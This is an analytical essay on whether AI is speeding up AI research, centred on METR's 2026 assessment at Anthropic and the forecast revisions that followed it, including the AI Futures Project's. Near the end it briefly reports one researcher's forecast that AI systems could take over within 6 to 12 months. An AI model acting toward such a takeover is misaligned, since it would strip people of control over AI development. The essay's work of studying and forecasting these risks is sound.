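The speed-up was initially close to this path. After Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April, Greenblatt estimated that it made research engineering about 1.75× as fast, although he had earlier not expected a gain of around 2× until early 2027. Task length was far behind the path by autumn, at least at OpenAI, where agents working alone still failed most tasks of four to eight hours. Greenblatt was also too cautious. The trend he relied on implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but METR already measured about that much for Mythos Preview in May.

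Insiders probably have an advantage in forecasting the next few months, because the models that will set new records in that time already exist inside their companies. OpenAI's year-ahead forecasts were right about its research intern and badly wrong about mathematics. For longer periods, there are only a few loosely worded forecasts, most of them for dates that have not yet passed. A better test would be to ask insiders and outsiders the same dated questions and compare their accuracy. LEAP does this to some extent, but few of its members work at leading AI companies.

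## Has progress sped up beyond the old trends, and how have forecasters responded?

Staff from METR, an outside group, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and saw evidence that AI companies normally keep internal. On November 5 they published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI to do AI research. Within weeks, several well-known forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier.

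### What METR saw and what it could publish

TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of the data that Anthropic shared. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) It included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency
- training compute in each domain
- staff numbers, and which employees were behind which advances
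- spending on AI agents over time
- the amount of code merged, staff surveys, and documents on research that AI had done alone

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring this kind of acceleration collected data and commented on the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to reveal whether they depended on redacted material, and the conclusions did depend on it.

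Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR.

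Even the full evidence did not settle the matter. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, much of the hidden data had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine them. METR writes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

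There is some reason to trust METR. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies let it use their models for free. The result also went against the expectations of METR's staff, who had thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, they reasoned that other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace.

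### The 1.9× estimate

The main public evidence of a speedup comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×, and some of their colleagues disagreed with the central estimate. This range is wider than the AECI's interval because it also accounts for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

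The estimate had been rising for weeks as new models came in. According to TheZvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5× or more. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7×. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

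TheZvi thinks that, with those three unreleased models included, one can no longer argue that Claude Mythos Preview brought a one-off jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. TheZvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still make that argument.

A one-off jump and a faster rate of progress can look the same in a single year of data, but they lead to very different results in later years. Suppose an index used to rise 14 points a year and then rises 27 in one year. The next year, it will rise 14 points if the extra 13 came from a one-off jump, or another 27 if the rate itself has nearly doubled. Three models trained within about four months are some evidence for a faster rate, but they probably share many methods, so they are not independent tests.

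METR's baseline could also be too low. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. In the example above, if the normal rate were 18 points a year, the speed-up would fall from 1.9× to 1.5×. But most of METR's baseline period comes after the acceleration that Epoch AI found around the first reasoning models in 2024. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress has sped up again from a rate that was already high by historical standards.

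The AECI also consists of tasks that software or a language model can grade, and METR is less sure that the acceleration extends to messier work. But the estimated acceleration could instead be too low, since METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the AECI had at times understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

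METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 times the old pace and other causes have added 0.2 times. Without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies its progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

The table repeats this for METR's whole range. The last column gives how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's staff, calculated with Greenblatt's formula from the previous section.

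| Pace compared with before | Pace without the extra help from AI | AI multiplies progress by | Staff would have to work faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.06× | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.7× | 3.5× |
| 3× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 6.1× |

The middle row requires a larger gain than the roughly 2.5× that Kwa estimated for Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter of 2026. A larger gain is plausible because the company had better models by October. But AI already helped a little during the baseline period, so the gain over working without AI would have to be somewhat larger than the table shows.

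Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the 12-fold gain were real, Greenblatt's formula would imply that overall progress was almost three times as fast, well above what METR found.

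METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had answered them with little effort and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey. It also faulted the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

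METR reports that AI still helps mostly as an assistant and makes few contributions entirely on its own. McCandlish writes that METR found that AI could not make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders who discounted the company's figures would therefore have underestimated the acceleration even more, although an AI company might be expected to exaggerate its progress, especially when it is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was.

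### Explanations other than AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It could check this directly, as no outsider can, because it had Anthropic's own compute figures for each domain. Training compute kept growing, but steady growth would only have sustained the old rate of progress. For compute to explain a doubling of that rate, its growth would have had to speed up.

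This finding is compatible with Wiblin's view that Mythos Preview improved so much because it was an unusually large model, if Anthropic put an ordinary year's growth in compute into one big model instead of several smaller steps. Capabilities would then jump when that model arrived, with no lasting change in the rate of progress.

Training compute is also only one input, since a company can hire more researchers or give them more computing power for experiments. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that growing inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and lists such causes among the reasons it could be overestimating the acceleration.

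A rough calculation shows how much room METR's guess leaves for this explanation. Suppose that Anthropic's staff and experimental compute both end up m times as large as they would have been on their earlier growth paths. In Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic research then goes m times as fast, and overall progress is

2/3 × m + 1/3

If other causes account for 20% of a doubling, they raise the pace to 1.2×, which gives an m of 1.3. If Anthropic's inputs were instead 1.75 times as large as on their earlier path, they would raise the pace to 1.5× and explain half of the doubling. Anthropic's headcount and experimental compute would show which case is closer to the truth, but companies keep such figures secret.

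Anthropic certainly had the money to expand. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the company's revenue grows about 10× a year and OpenAI's 3× to 4×. For leading AI companies together (not counting Google's Gemini), revenue growth rose from 3.2× in 2024 to 4.7× in 2025, and to an annual rate of 8× in 2026. Todd points out that this total can accelerate even if neither company does, because the faster-growing one makes up more of it each year. Suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5× a year, and another has $1 billion that grows 10×:

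| Year | First company | Second company | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 billion | |
| 1 | $35 billion | $10 billion | 4.1× |
| 2 | $123 billion | $100 billion | 4.9× |
| 3 | $429 billion | $1,000 billion | 6.4× |

The division between inputs and AI also depends partly on how analysts classify spending. When a company spends more on running AI agents for its researchers, one analyst may count that as a growing input and another may count the same spending as AI-driven acceleration.

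Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. If the industry's best models improve by 15 points a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up within the year, its models will have improved by 25 points. That is 1.7 times the industry's pace, although the frontier has not sped up. One would also expect a slow baseline if Anthropic had been behind.

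Public data fit this explanation fairly well. On Epoch AI's index, the best public score rose 16 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the long-run rate. If the whole industry had doubled its pace, the increase should have been nearer 30. But the index leaves out unreleased models, including those METR's result depends on and any OpenAI may have had. Catching up also can't explain progress beyond the point where Anthropic took the lead. A better test would compare several companies' best internal models on the same benchmarks, but nobody has published one.

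### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, told Decrypt in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more compute and organizational investment.

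A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to contradict this. In an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be supplying much of the extra effort the lab needs to maintain its old pace. AI would then be a major cause of the lab's progress without making it faster than before. Something may also have changed between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

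The companies' data are hard to compare because the companies use different indexes and disclose different information. In his comparison of benchmarks with real work, Naam made little use of Anthropic's data because the company had released less detailed figures than OpenAI and Google. The strongest evidence of acceleration therefore comes from Anthropic, the company whose daily work outsiders know least about. It would be a mistake to apply METR's 2× to the whole industry.

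### From *AI 2027* to later dates

The AI Futures Project is a useful example of how forecasters respond to such evidence because it has revised its dates several times, in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He was already known for "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 post that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the *AI 2027* team, describes the post as remarkably accurate up to 2025 but lists three errors. Kokotajlo predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never happened. He also expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened earlier, in 2022.

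The project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, which leads to human-level AI around the middle of the year and superintelligence by early 2028. The team was less certain than the title suggests, and the Astral Codex Ten post about it is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

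In December 2025, the project released a new forecasting model with later dates. The dates moved mainly because the project changed its assumptions, rather than because of a new trend in the data. In the new model, AI speeds up research less in the years before it can fully automate coding.

In February 2026, the project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. If everything in the scenario took 1.5 times as long, counting from April 2025, human-level AI would arrive around the middle of 2028 and superintelligence around the middle of 2029. The comparison used real data, but it covered less than a year, and the scenario's early months are a weak test of it because the acceleration it predicts comes late.

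The project moved its forecast dates earlier again in spring 2026. By then, METR had reported that time horizons were doubling faster among recent models and had estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The faster doubling is a trend across many models, but the Opus 4.6 estimate is a single, very uncertain data point.

### The revision of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led to the largest change. The project now tracks two milestones, a Superhuman AI Researcher that can take over AI research and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI that can automate all white-collar work. TheZvi quotes Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, as writing that his median for the first milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the project's forecasters now think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give the second a 35% to 65%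 chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland calls METR's report the biggest influence on these forecasts. The project calculates that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Benchmark trends had also sped up in a way that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance.

The February grading, which found the scenario 50% too fast, covered a range of predictions about 2025, while the November comparison, which found it five months too slow, concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research. Naam's data put the scenario far ahead of reality on the length of real tasks that agents can complete. AI seems to have accelerated research at Anthropic before agents could do the long, independent tasks that come first in the scenario. Either such tasks matter less for acceleration than the scenario assumes, or METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high.

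A doubled pace would not by itself bring the milestone forward to 2027. Suppose that in November 2026 a forecaster believed a Superhuman AI Researcher was four years away at the old pace. If the pace is s times the old one and doubles every D years, the wait T satisfies

s × (2^(T/D) − 1) × D / ln 2 = 4

and if the pace stays constant, the wait is simply 4/s. The results are:

| Pace of progress | Wait |
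|---|---|
| Stays at the old level | 48 months |
| 1.3× from now on | 37 months |
| 2× from now on | 24 months |
| 3× from now on | 16 months |
| 2× now, doubling every year | 15 months |
| 2× now, doubling every six months | 11 months |

Only the last row gives a date in 2027. Lifland's earlier median already allowed for some future acceleration, so the remaining progress would probably have taken more than four years at the old pace, and the pace would have to rise even faster to give a 2027 date. The forecast therefore depends on acceleration causing further acceleration.

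METR's evidence that progress could accelerate even more is weaker than its evidence that progress has already sped up. It saw no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in. It was not confident in its final view, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

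The November revision thus combined a measured change with a forecast of how it will continue. The measurements cover a year, and the supporting evidence from unreleased models covers only a few months. Moving a median by three years on that basis is defensible if the forecaster already believed that AI would speed up its own development and was mainly unsure when this would start. The same data justify a smaller change for someone who doubted that AI would have this effect.

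### Forecasters who expected less, and those who did not move as far

Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, according to TheZvi. Other estimates from early in the year were similar. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4× at the start of 2026 and 1.6× at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. In Greenblatt's formula, speed-ups of that size make overall progress 1.1× to 1.2× as fast.

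METR's central estimate is well above this, but Greenblatt's forecast could still be right because METR has not ruled out the low end of its range. If Anthropic's true pace is 1.3× the old one, AI multiplies its progress by about 1.2, as the first row of the earlier table shows.

Other forecasters saw confirmation that progress would be much faster. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on research automation and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, judged from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central figures have AI adding 0.8 times the old pace, which is slightly too low if the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,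 predicted very rapid progress, said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

These forecasts agree partly because most of them drew on the same assessment of one company. An error in the AECI baseline or in METR's reading of the redacted data would affect every forecast that relied on that assessment.

TheZvi thinks the revisions are in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why the report changed anyone's views so much, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months, and whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

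The criticism is partly fair, because Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5× or more in its own documents in September. But outsiders had good reason to discount a company's statements about itself, and they had less reason to after METR checked those statements against internal data. METR's report could therefore justify a larger revision than another statement from Anthropic would have, even with nearly the same number.
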